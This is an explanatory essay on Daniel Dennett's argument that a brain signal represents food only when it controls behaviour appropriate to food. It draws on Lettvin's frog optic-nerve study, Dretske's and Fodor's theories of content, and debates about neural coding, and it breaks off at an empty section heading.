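# Why a brain state counts as representing food only when it is linked to the behaviour it controls

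## The question and the terms needed to ask it

In the philosophy of mind, a theory of content explains how a physical state, such as a burst of activity in some nerve cells, can be about something. A person can think about dinner or about a cousin, but the brain consists of cells passing electrical impulses to one another, and it is hard to see what makes one set of impulses about dinner and another about the cousin. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett worked out an answer as a graduate student at Oxford in the 1960s. He held, roughly, that the causes of a brain state cannot by themselves determine what it is about, and that a state is about food only when it helps to control behaviour appropriate to food.

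Suppose a physiologist records from a cell in an animal's brain and finds that it fires whenever food is in view. It fires at bread, fruit and meat, and stops when she clears the table. She will probably call it a "food cell", and could easily go on to say that its firing represents food. What would justify that claim? She has found out when the cell fires. Whether the firing is about food seems to be a different question, and it is not clear that testing more foods would answer it.

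### Signals, information and content

Afferent nerve signals run inward, from the sense organs towards and through the brain, and efferent signals run outward, from the brain to the muscles and glands. When light from a piece of bread falls on the animal's retina, it sets off afferent activity that passes from cell to cell until it reaches the food cell. The activity that opens the jaw or starts the salivary glands is efferent. The physiologist found the food cell from the afferent side, by matching its firing to what she put in front of the animal, and she has not yet looked at where its output goes.

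A neural signal is a pattern of firing, in one or more nerve cells, that a stimulus or another signal produces. Daniel Dennett, in *The Mind and the Brain* (1965), the Oxford thesis in which he first set out the argument, reserves the word "signal" for the whole pattern of firings that a stimulus produces at one level of the nervous system. A single cell would be a poor signal for food, because many different stimuli can fire the same cell, and because cells die and misfire. Dennett cites a calculation by the computer scientist Michael Arbib that if each cell in a chain goes wrong one time in a hundred, a chain of only 70 cells gives the correct output about half the time. Brains avoid this problem by spreading each job over overlapping groups of cells. The "food cell" is therefore shorthand for what would more likely be a pattern across many cells, and the argument is the same for either.

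Information here means statistical dependence between a signal and a condition in the world, whether or not anything uses it. Suppose, for example, that food is in view 10 per cent of the time, and that the cell fires at 90 per cent of the moments when food is in view and at 5 per cent of the moments when it is not. In 1,000 moments, the cell would fire at 90 of the 100 with food and 45 of the 900 without. Food would then be in view at 90 of the 135 firings, so someone who learned only that the cell had just fired could raise their estimate of the chance of food from one in ten to two in three.

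Information theory puts a number on this. The mutual information between food (F) and firing (C) is

I(F; C) = Σ p(f, c) log₂ [ p(f, c) / (p(f) p(c)) ],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of food or no food with firing or silence. Here it comes to about 0.27 bits, out of the 0.47 bits that would remove all doubt about whether food is present. If the cell fired at a fifth of the foodless moments instead of a twentieth, the figure would drop to about 0.14. If it fired equally often with food and without, the figure would be zero. So information comes in degrees.

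Information in this sense cannot be false. Suppose that some of those 45 firings without food happened when a round brown pebble lay in front of the animal. The pebble firings do not count as errors. They are part of the record from which the physiologist works out how strong the dependence is, and they make it weaker. The measure also treats food and its absence alike. A cell that fired exactly when this one was silent would carry the same 0.27 bits about food.

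The content of a state is what the state is about, and it can be correct or mistaken. If the cell's firing has the content "food here", it is correct on the 90 occasions when food is there and mistaken on the other 45. A firing at a pebble is then a misrepresentation, a state whose content does not fit the actual situation. Each such firing is entirely mistaken, even though two-thirds of the cell's firings coincide with food.

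But calling the pebble firing a mistake assumes that the firing is about food. Its content could instead be "food or a round brown pebble", in which case the firing was correct. The physiologist's record of firings is the same under both proposals. Any theory of content has to give a reason for preferring one of them. It also has to allow for error, so it can't say that a signal's content is whatever set it off, because then no signal could be wrong.

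Dennett's vocabulary in 1965 is looser. He writes that a nerve impulse carries a "jot of information" (he would have liked "bit", but information theory had taken the word), which depends on the conditions under which the impulse fires. He adds in a footnote that those conditions determine it only in part, which leaves room for the argument that the link to behaviour matters too. A "jot" is somewhere between information and content as defined above.

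### The argument in three steps

Dennett's answer depends on what the animal does. A control structure is the part of a system that turns internal signals into organised behaviour. In the animal, it is whatever stops the search for food and starts the eating. Appropriate action is behaviour that serves the system's needs or goals, given what is actually in front of it. For example, chewing is appropriate when the animal has found bread, but not when it has found a pebble, however hungry it is.

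With those terms in place, the argument goes as follows.

1. Tracing a neural signal back to its causes yields only information. However exactly the physiologist establishes what makes the cell fire, what she has established is a dependence between firing and food.
2. A signal has content only if something in the system uses it.
3. The use must be control of action appropriate to what the signal is about. The cell's firing is about food only if it plays a part in controlling behaviour appropriate to food.

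A critic might agree that a signal's causes are not enough to make it a representation, and that it also needs a user, but still doubt that the use has to end in action. Perhaps it is enough if the signal feeds into memory, or into a calculation that never leads to movement.

Dennett still thinks a signal's causes matter. A signal that set off eating but fired at random, whether or not food was there, would also be a poor candidate for representing food. He requires both the right sort of source and the right sort of effect, and he disagrees with people who think the right source is enough.

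### From Taylor's book to Dennett's

Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality", a technical term that has little to do with intending to do things. Dennett and John Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. In the nineteenth century Franz Brentano used intentionality to distinguish mind from matter. He held that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object and that no physical phenomenon is. If he was right, the physiologist could complete her study of the brain without discovering that she wanted to write in her notebook.

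By the early 1960s there were two familiar ways of dealing with this. Strict behaviourists tried to build psychology out of stimuli and responses, leaving out beliefs and purposes. Their opponents kept beliefs and purposes, and held that explanations in those terms needed no support from physiology. Charles Taylor attacked the behaviourists in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). He insisted on purposes and goals and gave non-human animals a central place in the discussion. Early in his thesis, Dennett cites the book for the point that behaviourists themselves rarely describe bare motion. Someone who writes that a rat "grabbed the lever", for example, is already interpreting what its paw did.

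Dennett also took from Taylor the idea of a "centralist" theory, which would look for the basis of intentionality in events inside the nervous system as well as in stimuli and responses at its edges. He recalls in his foreword to Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (2015), a collection of essays on the 1969 book, that Taylor had mentioned this possibility but it was still largely unexamined. Dennett had asked a friend in medicine what brains were made of, and he thought that cells with many inputs and a modifiable output could form networks that learn by a kind of evolution. Such a network would need no clerk inside the head to sort incoming signals by meaning. The signals would then have to get their meaning in some other way, which Dennett's argument about action is an attempt to explain.

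Gilbert Ryle, who wrote *The Concept of Mind*, supervised Dennett's thesis, which is dated May 1965. The examiners were the philosopher A. J. Ayer and the neuroanatomist J. Z. Young. In the thesis, Dennett criticises Young in passing for supposing that we have to learn to see the world as we do. The word "intentionality" appears in the subtitle and almost nowhere else. Dennett explains in the preface that the term would have required too much exegesis, and that his discussion of the content of neural states is "in effect a physicalistic theory of intentionality".

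His argument is spread over three chapters. He begins with a rule, which he later calls a stopgap, that a signal has the content that p if it normally fires if and only if p. The physiologist's notebook entry would be roughly correct under that rule. He then describes how evolution could connect afferent signals to useful responses, before returning to revise the stopgap. Content is now determined "in part by sensory confrontation, in part by exhibited functional capacities", meaning partly by what the animal has met and partly by what the resulting state can do. His clearest example is a dog that burns itself. If the change this leaves in the dog's brain does not lead it to avoid fires, there is no reason to say that the change stores the information that fire hurts, no matter what caused the change.

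Dennett spent the next few years at the University of California, Irvine, turning the thesis into a book. Philosophers kept rejecting his articles. He found better company among the artificial intelligence researchers there and with the psychobiologist James McGaugh, and he credits the non-philosophers with most of the improvements on what he now calls the "naive stumblings" of the dissertation. He sent off the manuscript in the summer of 1967, a referee mislaid it, and *Content and Consciousness* came out in 1969.

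When Dennett rewrote the work, he kept nearly the same wording for the story of three strains of primitive organism that respond differently to the same contact, one by retreating, one by wriggling and one by advancing. In both versions, he also denies that content is an extra ingredient that a neurologist might discover in a signal. He compares ascribing content to interpreting a formal mathematical system, which makes the system easier to understand without changing it. It is therefore best to ask when it is right to say that the food cell's firing represents food.

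Judging by the passages reproduced in Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's collection, Dennett's book differs from his thesis mostly in how general the argument is and how hard he presses it. In the thesis he had found the dependence of content on behaviour "particularly plain" in stored information, as with the burnt dog. In the book he applies the argument to perception, using an organism whose brain produces a certain signal if and only if food is present. If the signal does not lead to eating or to anything else appropriate, he writes, there is no reason to say that the organism has discriminated the food as food. This example is bolder because most people would expect the cause of a perceptual signal to be enough to settle what it represents, whereas it is natural to ask what difference a memory makes to later conduct.

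The book's claim about afferent signals is also blunter. In the thesis, Dennett lets the neurologist give a signal provisional content based on its stimulus conditions, then warns that knowing these "is not enough". In the book, no afferent signal has the significance "A" until the efferent side of the brain has taken it that way. By this he means that the efferent side must have produced a response, or set up controls for a response, that would be appropriate to an A if nothing interfered. Since setting up controls is enough, the animal need not actually move. Two pages later he names two factors that fix content, "its normal source in stimulation, and whatever appropriate further efferent effects it has". This is close to the 1965 formula, but it now includes the word "appropriate", which had previously appeared in the surrounding discussion.

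The book also takes up the vocabulary that the thesis had avoided. Brentano had drawn a line between two kinds of phenomenon, and Dennett redraws it between sentences about what an animal believes, wants or recognises and sentences about its physical parts and motions. The problem is then to say which physical facts justify using a sentence of the first kind.

Finally, the book distinguishes information for an observer from information for the animal. The physiologist can use the food cell as a food alarm by noting on her instruments when it fires, even if the animal makes no use of it. Dennett argues that for information to be the animal's own, the animal must have some use for it, which requires having needs.

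## Why tracing a signal back to its causes does not tell what it means

The food cell is imaginary, but by 1965 physiologists had traced some real signals back to their causes in fine detail. One of the studies Dennett cites in his thesis is *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, on the frog's optic nerve. Its afferent analysis is very thorough, so it is a fair test of how far such analysis can go.

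### What the frog's optic nerve carries

Earlier physiologists had shone small spots of light on the retina and sorted the fibres of the optic nerve by whether they fired when the spot came on, when it went off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that spots of light were the wrong thing to show a frog. They decided to show it things it would eat, things it would flee from, and a range of shapes, still and moving, and then work out what the stimuli that fired each fibre had in common.

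The experimenters opened a small flap of bone behind the frog's eye, or over the part of the brain where the optic nerve ends, and put a fine electrode among the nerve fibres. The frog lay under a damp cloth to keep it still, with a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across in front of its eye. The experimenters attached magnets to small objects and moved them around the inside of the hemisphere with a larger magnet on the outside. They measured everything in degrees of the frog's view. Each fibre responded to events in one patch of that view, called its receptive field. Nearly all the fibres fell into four classes.

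| Fibres | Width of receptive field | What makes them fire |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | about 2° | a sharp edge that moves in, and goes on firing them if it stops there |
| Convexity | larger, for example 7° | a small dark object with a curved or pointed edge |
| Moving edge | about 12° | any distinguishable edge, but only while it moves |
| Dimming | about 15° | a drop in the light, especially near the centre of the field |

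A few further fibres fired faster the darker it was over a wide area.

The convexity fibres impressed the experimenters most. One of these fibres fires when a small dark object enters its field, and fires more if the object moves about in jerks. It does not respond to a long straight edge. When the experimenters pushed a dark square 8° wide through a field 7° wide, the fibre did not fire if a side entered first, but fired well if a corner did. It also did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

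Lettvin and colleagues admit that they felt tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and it is easy to see why. But their recordings do not single out bugs. In the tests they illustrate, the stimuli were black discs and rectangles. The name is attractive because of what they say about frogs in general, which is that a frog leaps at anything of insect size that moves like an insect, including a scrap of dangled meat, and will starve among food that keeps still. The frogs on the cork platform were not leaping at anything. Anyone who calls the fibre a bug perceiver is therefore relying on what frogs do as well as on what fires the fibre. (Whether its signal is about bugs, food or small dark things is a long dispute of its own.)

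### Dennett's stopgap

Dennett's first rule was that a signal has the content that p if it normally fires when, and only when, p is true. His summary of this kind of research describes a cell that fires when, and only when, a small, dark, moving object is in view. By the rule, the cell's firing has the content "small, dark, moving object here".

Even the frog's fibres do not quite fit this rule. If a dark disc enters the field of a convexity fibre and stops, the fibre goes on firing for a long time. If the lights then go out for a tenth of a second, the firing stops for good, although the disc is still there when they come back on. The frog faces the same scene before and after the darkness, but the fibre fires only before. We could add this history to p, the condition the fibre is supposed to signal ("a small dark object has come in, and no darkness has followed"), but the more exact p becomes,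 the less it resembles anything that would matter to a frog. Lettvin and colleagues used a different rule, naming each fibre after the quality that excites it most. Their rule tolerates weak responses to other things, but it would oddly make the fibre a disc detector if an experimenter's disc excited it more than any real fly.

The word "normally" causes more trouble. If it means "usually", then what the food cell represents depends on how many pebbles there are. Moving the animal to a stony field could change what the cell represents without altering the animal's brain. If it means "when the system works as it should", then the rule needs an account of what the system should do, which a list of the things that make the cell fire does not provide.

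Dennett himself had two reasons for calling the rule a stopgap. One was the case of the burnt dog. The other was that the stimulus conditions don't settle which words the neurologist should use to state what a signal is about. A visual signal depends on both an object and a pattern of light on the retina, so she has to decide at what point to start describing signals as being about objects. Dennett suggests that the best point may be after signals from sight and touch have come together. But he allows an earlier start in some animals, on the grounds that their brains already use purely visual signals to deal with objects. He is therefore using what the brain does with the signal to settle a question that its causes left open.

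### Why an inner reader does not help

Dennett uses ordinary neurology to argue that a physiologist could not find a signal's content by examining the signal itself, however closely she looked. The impulses that travel along nerve fibres are all the same size, and they come faster when the stimulus is more intense. Impulses from the eye do not differ in any apparent way from impulses from the ear, and their rate generally has no relation to the frequency of the light or sound. He even suggests that if someone could swap an infant's auditory and visual nerves where they reach the brain, the child would grow up seeing colours and hearing sounds as usual, because the two parts of the brain would exchange functions. This is a bold prediction about an operation he considered impossible in practice, but his main point does not depend on it. Nothing in an impulse shows where it came from, and the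 fibre it arrives along makes a difference only because of what that fibre is connected to.

Dennett denies that later cells in the brain read the signal. In his simplified account, each excitatory input counts as plus one and each inhibitory input as minus one, and a cell with a threshold of three fires whenever the total reaches three, regardless of what caused those inputs.

Adding a separate reader inside the brain to interpret the signal would only move the problem. To read "food here" off a pattern of firing, the reader would have to know that the pattern goes with food, so it would need a state of its own that was about food. If that state were about food only because a second reader interpreted it, the second reader would need such a state too, and so on without end. Dennett uses a regress of the same form against the idea that we withdraw from harmful things because they cause painful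 sensations. He asks how the brain recognises which sensations are painful, if it has to do so before it can withdraw from them.

In *Content and Consciousness*, Dennett scorned theories that replaced the little man in the brain with a committee. He later called his scorn a big mistake. A committee is an improvement if each member has a simpler job than the whole committee, and if the simplest members do only what a threshold could do. In *Reductionism ad absurdum*, Nizami denies that a committee lets Dennett get rid of the little man. He argues that neuroscientists who examine trains of impulses and infer what is happening are standing in for an observer they have tacitly placed inside the brain. That seems a reasonable suspicion about some explanations, though it has less force against a committee whose lowest members only add up their inputs, since they infer nothing. But if nobody in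 the brain reads the impulses, their content must come from something other than a reader.

None of this refutes the view that a signal's causes determine what it means. On that view, a signal is about food because food causes it, so it can be about food without a reader, even if all impulses are alike.

### One signal, many causes

Every signal has many causes, which is a problem for anyone who defines a signal's meaning by what caused it. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, gives the example of someone whose brain represents a dog. The dog causes the representation, but so do the dog's ancestors and the photons that hit the retina. If a state represented everything that caused it, this one would represent all of them, as well as any cat the person mistook for a dog.

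Different stimuli can also fire the same cell, which is one reason Dennett looks for content in patterns across many cells. He compares such a pattern to a crossword, where each clue is ambiguous but the clues together leave roughly one solution. He sees no theoretical reason why the ambiguity should disappear before the last rank of cells, which make muscles contract. Those cells are unambiguous because each triggers a definite motion. If he is right, a physiologist who works inwards from the senses may never find a signal with only one kind of cause.

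Perhaps she could measure how strongly the signal depends on each candidate and pick the strongest. Suppose that food is in front of the animal on 50 of 100 occasions, and that the food cell fires on 45 of those and on 5 of the others. Food is present half the time and the cell fires half the time, so by chance each of the four combinations would come up a quarter of the time. The mutual information is then

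I(F; C) = 2 × 0.45 log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

The most it could have been here is one bit.

This sum depends only on the four counts. Suppose all the food in the animal's surroundings is sweet and nothing else is sweet. Sweetness is then present on the same 50 occasions as food, so the counts do not change and the cell also carries 0.53 bits about sweetness. The same is true of any property that is present exactly when food is. The physiologist can separate food from sweetness by introducing bland food, but she cannot separate two properties that a law of nature ties together.

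The cell's firing can also depend more strongly on other things than on food. Suppose the cell fires when, and only when, one of a certain range of light patterns falls on the retina. These patterns then occurred on exactly the 50 occasions when the cell fired, so the cell carries a full bit of information about them. If the strongest statistical dependence determined what the cell represents, it would represent light on the animal's retina, not food. Nearer causes generally have this advantage, because each stage between the food and the cell can lose information about the food but cannot add any.

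Suppose a surgeon cuts the fibre that carries the cell's output. If the cut does not disturb the cell's own firing, the cell still fires on 45 of the occasions with food and 5 of those without, so its firing still carries 0.53 bits of information about food. Lettvin and colleagues observed something similar in the frog. When they turned off the light, the electrical potential on the surface of the frog's visual brain began to oscillate violently. They then cut the optic nerve, put the electrode on the stump attached to the eye, and got the same record. The fibres still responded to the dark, although their signals no longer reached the brain.

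A causal theorist can reply that the severed cell still represents food, but the animal can no longer use it. That reply is consistent with the arithmetic. Anyone who thinks the cut changes what the cell represents will need something besides mutual information to explain why.

### Dretske's stricter kind of information

The American philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that an average measured in bits was not content, but he thought information could still give rise to content. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he starts from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication and ends by treating meaning as a certain kind of information-carrying role. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is F if the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal, and would have been less than 1 without it. This probability also depends on what the receiver already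 knows. Someone who knows that a covered dish holds either bread or a stone can learn that it holds bread from a signal that only rules out the stone.

Dretske's definition is very demanding, because a cell carries the information that food is present only if the probability of food, given that the cell fires, is 1. In the worked case, the food cell fires 50 times and food is there on 45 of them, so the probability is 0.9 and the cell does not carry that information. Rogers (2007) notes that the dependence has to be lawful and without exceptions, and has to hold whether or not anyone knows the law. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks that insisting on a probability of 1 was a mistake, although probably not one that defeats the general plan. Dretske insisted on it because he wanted information to survive being passed along a chain. If each link were right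 only nine times out of ten, the chance that seven links in a row all held would be below a half.

Dretske also had to choose among the many pieces of information that one signal carries, because a signal that guarantees that there is bread also guarantees that there is food. To do this, he distinguishes digital from analogue form. In his example, if I tell you that a cup has coffee in it, you get that information in digital form, with nothing more specific about the cup or the coffee. A photograph gives you the same information in analogue form, together with more specific information, such as roughly how much coffee there is and the shape of the cup. Dretske (1983), *Knowledge and the flow of information*, a summary of his book, uses this distinction to explain the difference between seeing a duck and recognising it as a duck.

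For Dretske, the content of a state is the information it carries in digital form. A cell that fired without fail at bread, fruit and meat, and at nothing else, would have the content "food", because its firing would not indicate which food was present. If the cell fires at bread from any angle and in any light, no particular pattern of light on the retina follows from its firing. This only partly rules out retinal patterns as the content, because it does follow that one of a long list of patterns is present.

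The harder problem is explaining how a signal can be wrong. If a signal carries the information that food is present only when food is certain to be present, it can never carry that information falsely. Dretske's solution was to fix the signal's content during a period of learning. If a trainer shows the animal food, and nothing that looks like food, until the cell fires reliably, its firing from then on has the content "food". If the cell later fires when the animal meets a pebble, it misrepresents the pebble as food.

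The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that separating the learning period from what comes afterwards cannot settle what the cell's firing means. If a pebble had turned up during training, the cell would have fired in response to it. So even during training, the firing guaranteed only that there was food or a pebble, and it was luck that no pebbles appeared. Dretske could not rely on that luck, because he wanted the connection between the firing and food to follow from laws of nature.

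A more promising reply seems to be that training involves correction, so an animal that responds to pebbles learns to stop. But this reply no longer relies on causes alone, because the trainer corrects what the animal does, and an animal without a trainer finds out about pebbles by biting them. Dretske moved in this direction. In 1981 he already held that a structure with content counts as a belief only if it helps to shape what the system does. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he argued that action also helps to fix the content, since an internal indicator acquires the function of indicating something when learning recruits it, because of what it indicates, to control movement.

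### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted a theory that mentioned neither learning nor use. The one he developed in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990) depends on comparing the laws that connect a signal to its causes. Suppose that both food and pebbles make the cell fire. On this theory, the firing means food if pebbles make the cell fire only because food does, and not the other way round. If food stopped making the cell fire, pebbles would stop too, but if pebbles stopped making it fire, food would still do so. The pebble connection then depends asymmetrically on the food connection, and the firings caused by pebbles are errors.

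Fodor can allow for error without a learning period. He can also allow that a cell means food even if pebbles cause most of its firings, which no theory based on counting can do. His idea is most convincing for words. People who see a cow on a dark night and say "horse" do so only because that is their word for horses. If they stopped using the word for horses, they would have no reason to use it for the cow, but if their eyesight improved, they would still use it for horses.

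It is harder to find an asymmetry between bread and the pebble in the food cell. Suppose both fire the cell because they throw the same pattern of light on the retina. Any change in the cell that stops it firing at one will stop it firing at the other, so the dependence runs both ways. There is an asymmetry between bread and the pattern. If the pattern stopped firing the cell, bread would stop firing it too, but if bread came to look different, the pattern would still fire it. Fodor's test therefore wrongly implies that the firing means the pattern.

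Fodor replied that horses produce no single pattern on the eye. A horse can affect the eye in endlessly many ways, and he denied that an open-ended list of patterns could figure in a law. This reply may work for people and horses, but it works much less well for a frog's convexity fibre, because we can describe what makes one fire in a few sentences.

A natural way to restore the asymmetry is to appeal to learning. The animal gets nothing from biting pebbles, so if it could learn to tell them from food, it would stop responding to them and go on responding to food. Fodor could accept this as an explanation of why the asymmetry between the laws exists, and still hold that content consists in the laws and not in whatever produced them. But if the asymmetry exists because the animal would learn from its mistakes, severing the cell's output removes it, since the cell's firing no longer leads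 to any biting. If the asymmetry has some other source, Fodor needs to explain what it is. He and Dennett therefore disagree about whether the asymmetry could exist in a system that did nothing with its signals.

### What neuroscientists mean by a code

Neuroscientists often say that a cell "encodes" a feature of the world, which can make the gap between a signal's causes and its content look smaller than it is. Romain Brette criticised this way of talking in an earlier article, and in *Neural coding* (2019) he replies to commentators on it. He accepts that "the neuron encodes the stimulus" can simply report a correlation, but he objects when someone adds that the brain decodes, reads or interprets the code. The experimenter can decode the firing because she has a record of which stimuli she presented and how the cell responded, but the animal has no such record. Brette quotes two commentators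 who agree with him, Mirski and Bickhard, who argue that an encoding needs an interpreter who already knows about both the signal and what it stands for, which leads back to the regress of inner readers.

Some heart cells fire faster when a person runs faster, so their firing carries information about running speed. Schultz and Gava, who defend talk of neural codes, deny that these cells encode speed, because a reasonable coding analysis would have to identify the right variables. Brette replies that which variables are right is exactly what needs defining. Schultz and Gava had described a neural code as the rules by which events in the world map on to neural activity, and that description does not exclude the heart. Brette's reply seems correct. The most obvious reason to exclude the heart is that the body does not use those cells to find out how fast it is running, and that reason concerns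 what happens after the firing.

De Wit and colleagues agree that researchers concentrate too much on what an experimenter can decode from neural activity (the same complaint applies to decoding from brain scans), and they propose asking what the brain itself could decode from it. Brette answers that "decode" is still a metaphor, because the brain does not literally turn its own activity back into a description of the stimulus. He is right about the word, but the claim that later stages of the brain respond differently depending on a given feature of the activity is literal, and an experimenter has to follow the signal forwards to test it.

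Lehky and Sereno suggest that the problem comes from studying single cells, and that the relations among the responses of a whole population would give a code that did not refer to anything outside. Brette sees no difference in principle, because it is still the observer who notices them. Garson defends the coding metaphor on historical grounds, doubting that the physiologist Edgar Adrian could have asked in the early twentieth century how firing relates to the stimulus without thinking in terms of codes. But Brette points out that meteorologists study how air pressure relates to rain without supposing that one encodes the other.

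He accepts the vocabulary in some cases. He agrees that one can sensibly treat the optic nerve, a bottleneck between the eye and the brain, as a communication channel and ask how noisy or redundant it is. He also accepts representation, which he wants to explain through processes in the organism. But he thinks that treating the retina as a channel leaves out other, equally relevant ways of looking at it. His example is the work of Lettvin and colleagues, in which the frog's retina already takes part in the frog's reaction to the things that matter to it.

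## What the link to action adds: the food-detecting animal

In *Content and Consciousness*, Dennett describes an organism with a signal that fires in response to food but leads to no appropriate behaviour. Nothing else, such as a pebble, ever sets the signal off, so it passes even Dretske's strict test. But the animal could starve beside a loaf of bread while the signal fired, so Dennett sees no reason to say that it has discriminated the food as food.

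The animal's brain responds to food and to nothing else, so in a minimal sense it discriminates food, but this does not show that it represents food as food. Suppose the signal made the animal crawl under the loaf and stay there until dark. We would more naturally say that it took the loaf for shelter. If the signal made it pack the loaf into the wall of its nest, it would be treating the loaf as building material. The signal has the same causes in each case, so a physiologist who traced only those causes could not tell these animals apart.

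A causal theorist might answer that all these animals represent food and simply do odd things with it, as a person might prop a door open with a stale loaf. But the person would also eat bread if he were hungry enough, and will probably buy more tomorrow. If he did none of this, it would be hard to see why we should say he recognises the loaf as food, and the nest-builder does none of it because it has only one response.

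### How a blind response becomes the right one

If content depends on a suitable link between signal and action, Dennett needs to explain how brains come to have such links when nobody inside them understands the signals. His thesis starts with simple organisms in which a touch on the surface produces electrical activity, which in turn produces a movement. He describes three strains that move differently when touched. Strain A contracts or backs off, strain B shivers or wriggles slightly, and strain C moves towards the point of contact and engulfs whatever is there. Each strain responds in the same way whatever touches it. If most touches come from something harmful, A survives, B tends to die off and C quickly disappears. If most come from food, the opposite happens.

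We can put numbers on this. Suppose that food causes a touch with probability q, and that something harmful causes it otherwise. Engulfing food gains the organism 2 units of energy, engulfing something harmful costs it 3, and backing off has no effect either way. The average result of engulfing is then

2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3.

Engulfing gains the organism 0.5 on average where q = 0.7 and loses it 1 where q = 0.4. The organism, its signal and its response are the same in both places, but the link between signal and response is appropriate only in the first.

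Selection can act on differences as small as these. Suppose each organism is touched once in its life and leaves offspring in proportion to 10 plus its gain or loss. If strains A and C start in equal numbers, after 50 generations C makes up about 92 per cent of the two strains together when q = 0.7, and about 0.5 per cent when q = 0.4.

Which strain survives depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as on which cause is more common, though Dennett writes as if only the more common cause mattered. With these figures, engulfing breaks even at q = 0.6. At q = 0.55, engulfing still loses 0.25 on average, even though most touches come from food.

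A causal theorist could object that lowering q from 0.7 to 0.4 changes how often each cause occurs, and so changes the information the signal carries. We can avoid this by keeping q at 0.7 and instead making the harmful things more poisonous, so that the result of engulfing one is −6. The average result of engulfing is now 1.4 − 1.8 = −0.4, and selection favours backing off. The signal carries exactly as much information about food as before, but in the strain that survives, it serves to move the organism away from harm. If it is about anything, it is about danger, even though seven in ten of its firings are false alarms set off by food.

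This case is a problem for Dennett's later phrase "normal source in stimulation". The normal source of a signal can't be the most frequent one, because then this signal would be about food. It has to be something more like the source that explains why the response survived. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan later built her theory of content on a similar idea.

Selection also favours organisms that respond differently to different signals. Suppose rough contacts usually come from something harmful and smooth ones from food. A strain that backs away from both avoids injury but starves, while one that backs away only from rough contacts survives.

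Dennett allows descriptions that imply content, such as "seeking out food", only after natural selection has acted. The first members of strain A to back away from something harmful did so because of their physical connections, and they were lucky. He would not say that they withdrew from a painful stimulus. After selection, one can add that the connections exist because they were appropriate, although no being ever recognised them as appropriate.

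On this account, evolution is unlikely to produce an elaborate food detector whose output is never used, like the one in the book. Dennett similarly remarks that advanced eyes would be no use to an animal that could not control its movements over long distances, so evolution could not have produced such eyes without that control. An unused food detector might still result from an injury, or arise as a by-product of something else. Physiologists can often infer content correctly from causes alone, probably because such detectors are rare. When they find a signal that closely tracks food, it usually does have some use, even if they haven't looked for it.

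### How learning adds new links

Natural selection is slow, and an animal needs to respond to signals its ancestors never encountered. Dennett therefore adds a process of association inside the brain. A neutral signal that regularly accompanies or closely precedes a pain signal comes to trigger withdrawal even without the pain signal. He calls such signals "harbingers". A harbinger is marked out as a warning only by its regular relation to pain signals and the withdrawal it now triggers. Other signals can then become harbingers of harbingers, and the same process can work with food and other benefits. In this way, an animal can learn to avoid things it would otherwise have had to bump into.

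Suppose the organism lives in the place where q = 0.4 and engulfing everything loses 1 per touch on average. A smell accompanies 90 per cent of the touches from food and 10 per cent of the harmful ones, so in 100 touches it is present for 36 of the 40 from food and 6 of the 60 harmful ones. An organism that engulfs only when the smell is present gains 72 and loses 18, an average net gain of 0.54 per touch. The smell was already a good sign of food before the organism learned anything, since 36 of the 42 touches it accompanied came from food. Learning gave the smell some control over what the organism did, without changing how reliably it indicated food.

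Taylor had pointed out that psychologists found it hard to explain how a stimulus leads to the right response. Dennett thinks the difficulty comes from picturing the afferent and efferent sides of the brain as separate regions that something has to connect. He suggests that they start out richly but meaninglessly interconnected, and that the brain mostly has to weed out bad connections. Much of this depends on pain signals. An animal that kept advancing on whatever was hurting it would be unlikely to survive, so pain signals must be able to block the efferent signals that oppose withdrawal. Efferent signals that help the animal get away are not blocked, and because firing tends to lower a cell's threshold, the cells that produce them become more likely to fire again. Useless but harmless habits can also survive, and Dennett gives a happy dog's tail-wagging as a possible example.

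Dennett (1974) later connected this process with the Law of Effect, the principle that an animal tends to repeat responses that have good results. He describes a population of stimulus-response pairs, matched more or less at random, from which reinforcers mechanically select the ones that happen to be appropriate. He values the principle because, unlike an appeal to an inner reader, it does not explain intelligence in terms of intelligence.

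### What the criterion requires

Taking the thesis and the book together, we can state Dennett's criterion as follows. A signal in an animal's brain is about food only if

1. food is its normal source;
2. it triggers, facilitates or inhibits other signals so as to produce behaviour, or to set up controls for behaviour; and
3. that behaviour would be appropriate to food, given the animal's needs, if nothing interfered.

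The burnt dog shows that a brain state needs more than the right source to represent something. If the dog goes on walking into fires, we have no reason to say that its brain has stored the information that fire hurts. Suppose another dog avoids fires because of a tumour, though it has never been near a fire. It behaves the right way, but no stimulus in its past connects its brain state with fire. Dennett says that we can't ascribe content to a neural structure without knowing its stimulus origin, because without that we can't give the evolutionary story that would explain why the structure survived.

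The words "if nothing interfered" allow for an animal that recognises food but leaves it alone. Dennett imagines an experimenter who puts a steak on thin ice and records from the brain of a dog that refuses to fetch it. The sight of the steak produces visual signals that trigger salivation and the efferent activity that normally comes before the dog approaches or attacks something. But other signals block that efferent activity, and the experimenter traces them to structures that developed when the dog fell through thin ice in the past. Dennett gives the visual signals the content "there's a steak", although the dog never moves towards it. A mouse that smells food but runs from a hawk is a similar case, because the signals from the hawk outweigh those from the food.

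"Appropriate" is the vaguest word in the criterion. In the thesis it specifically means contributing to survival, and Dennett admits that plenty of behaviour does not do this ("If mice made no mistakes, hawks would go hungry"). Evolution corrects mistakes most strictly when they directly affect survival. The less directly a behaviour affects survival, the less clear it is what end the behaviour should be appropriate for. The criterion is therefore easiest to apply to food, pain and predators. It is much harder to apply to someone's brain states while she studies medieval history, which Dennett thinks has only the slightest relevance to the control of behaviour.

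### Dretske and the recruitment of indicators

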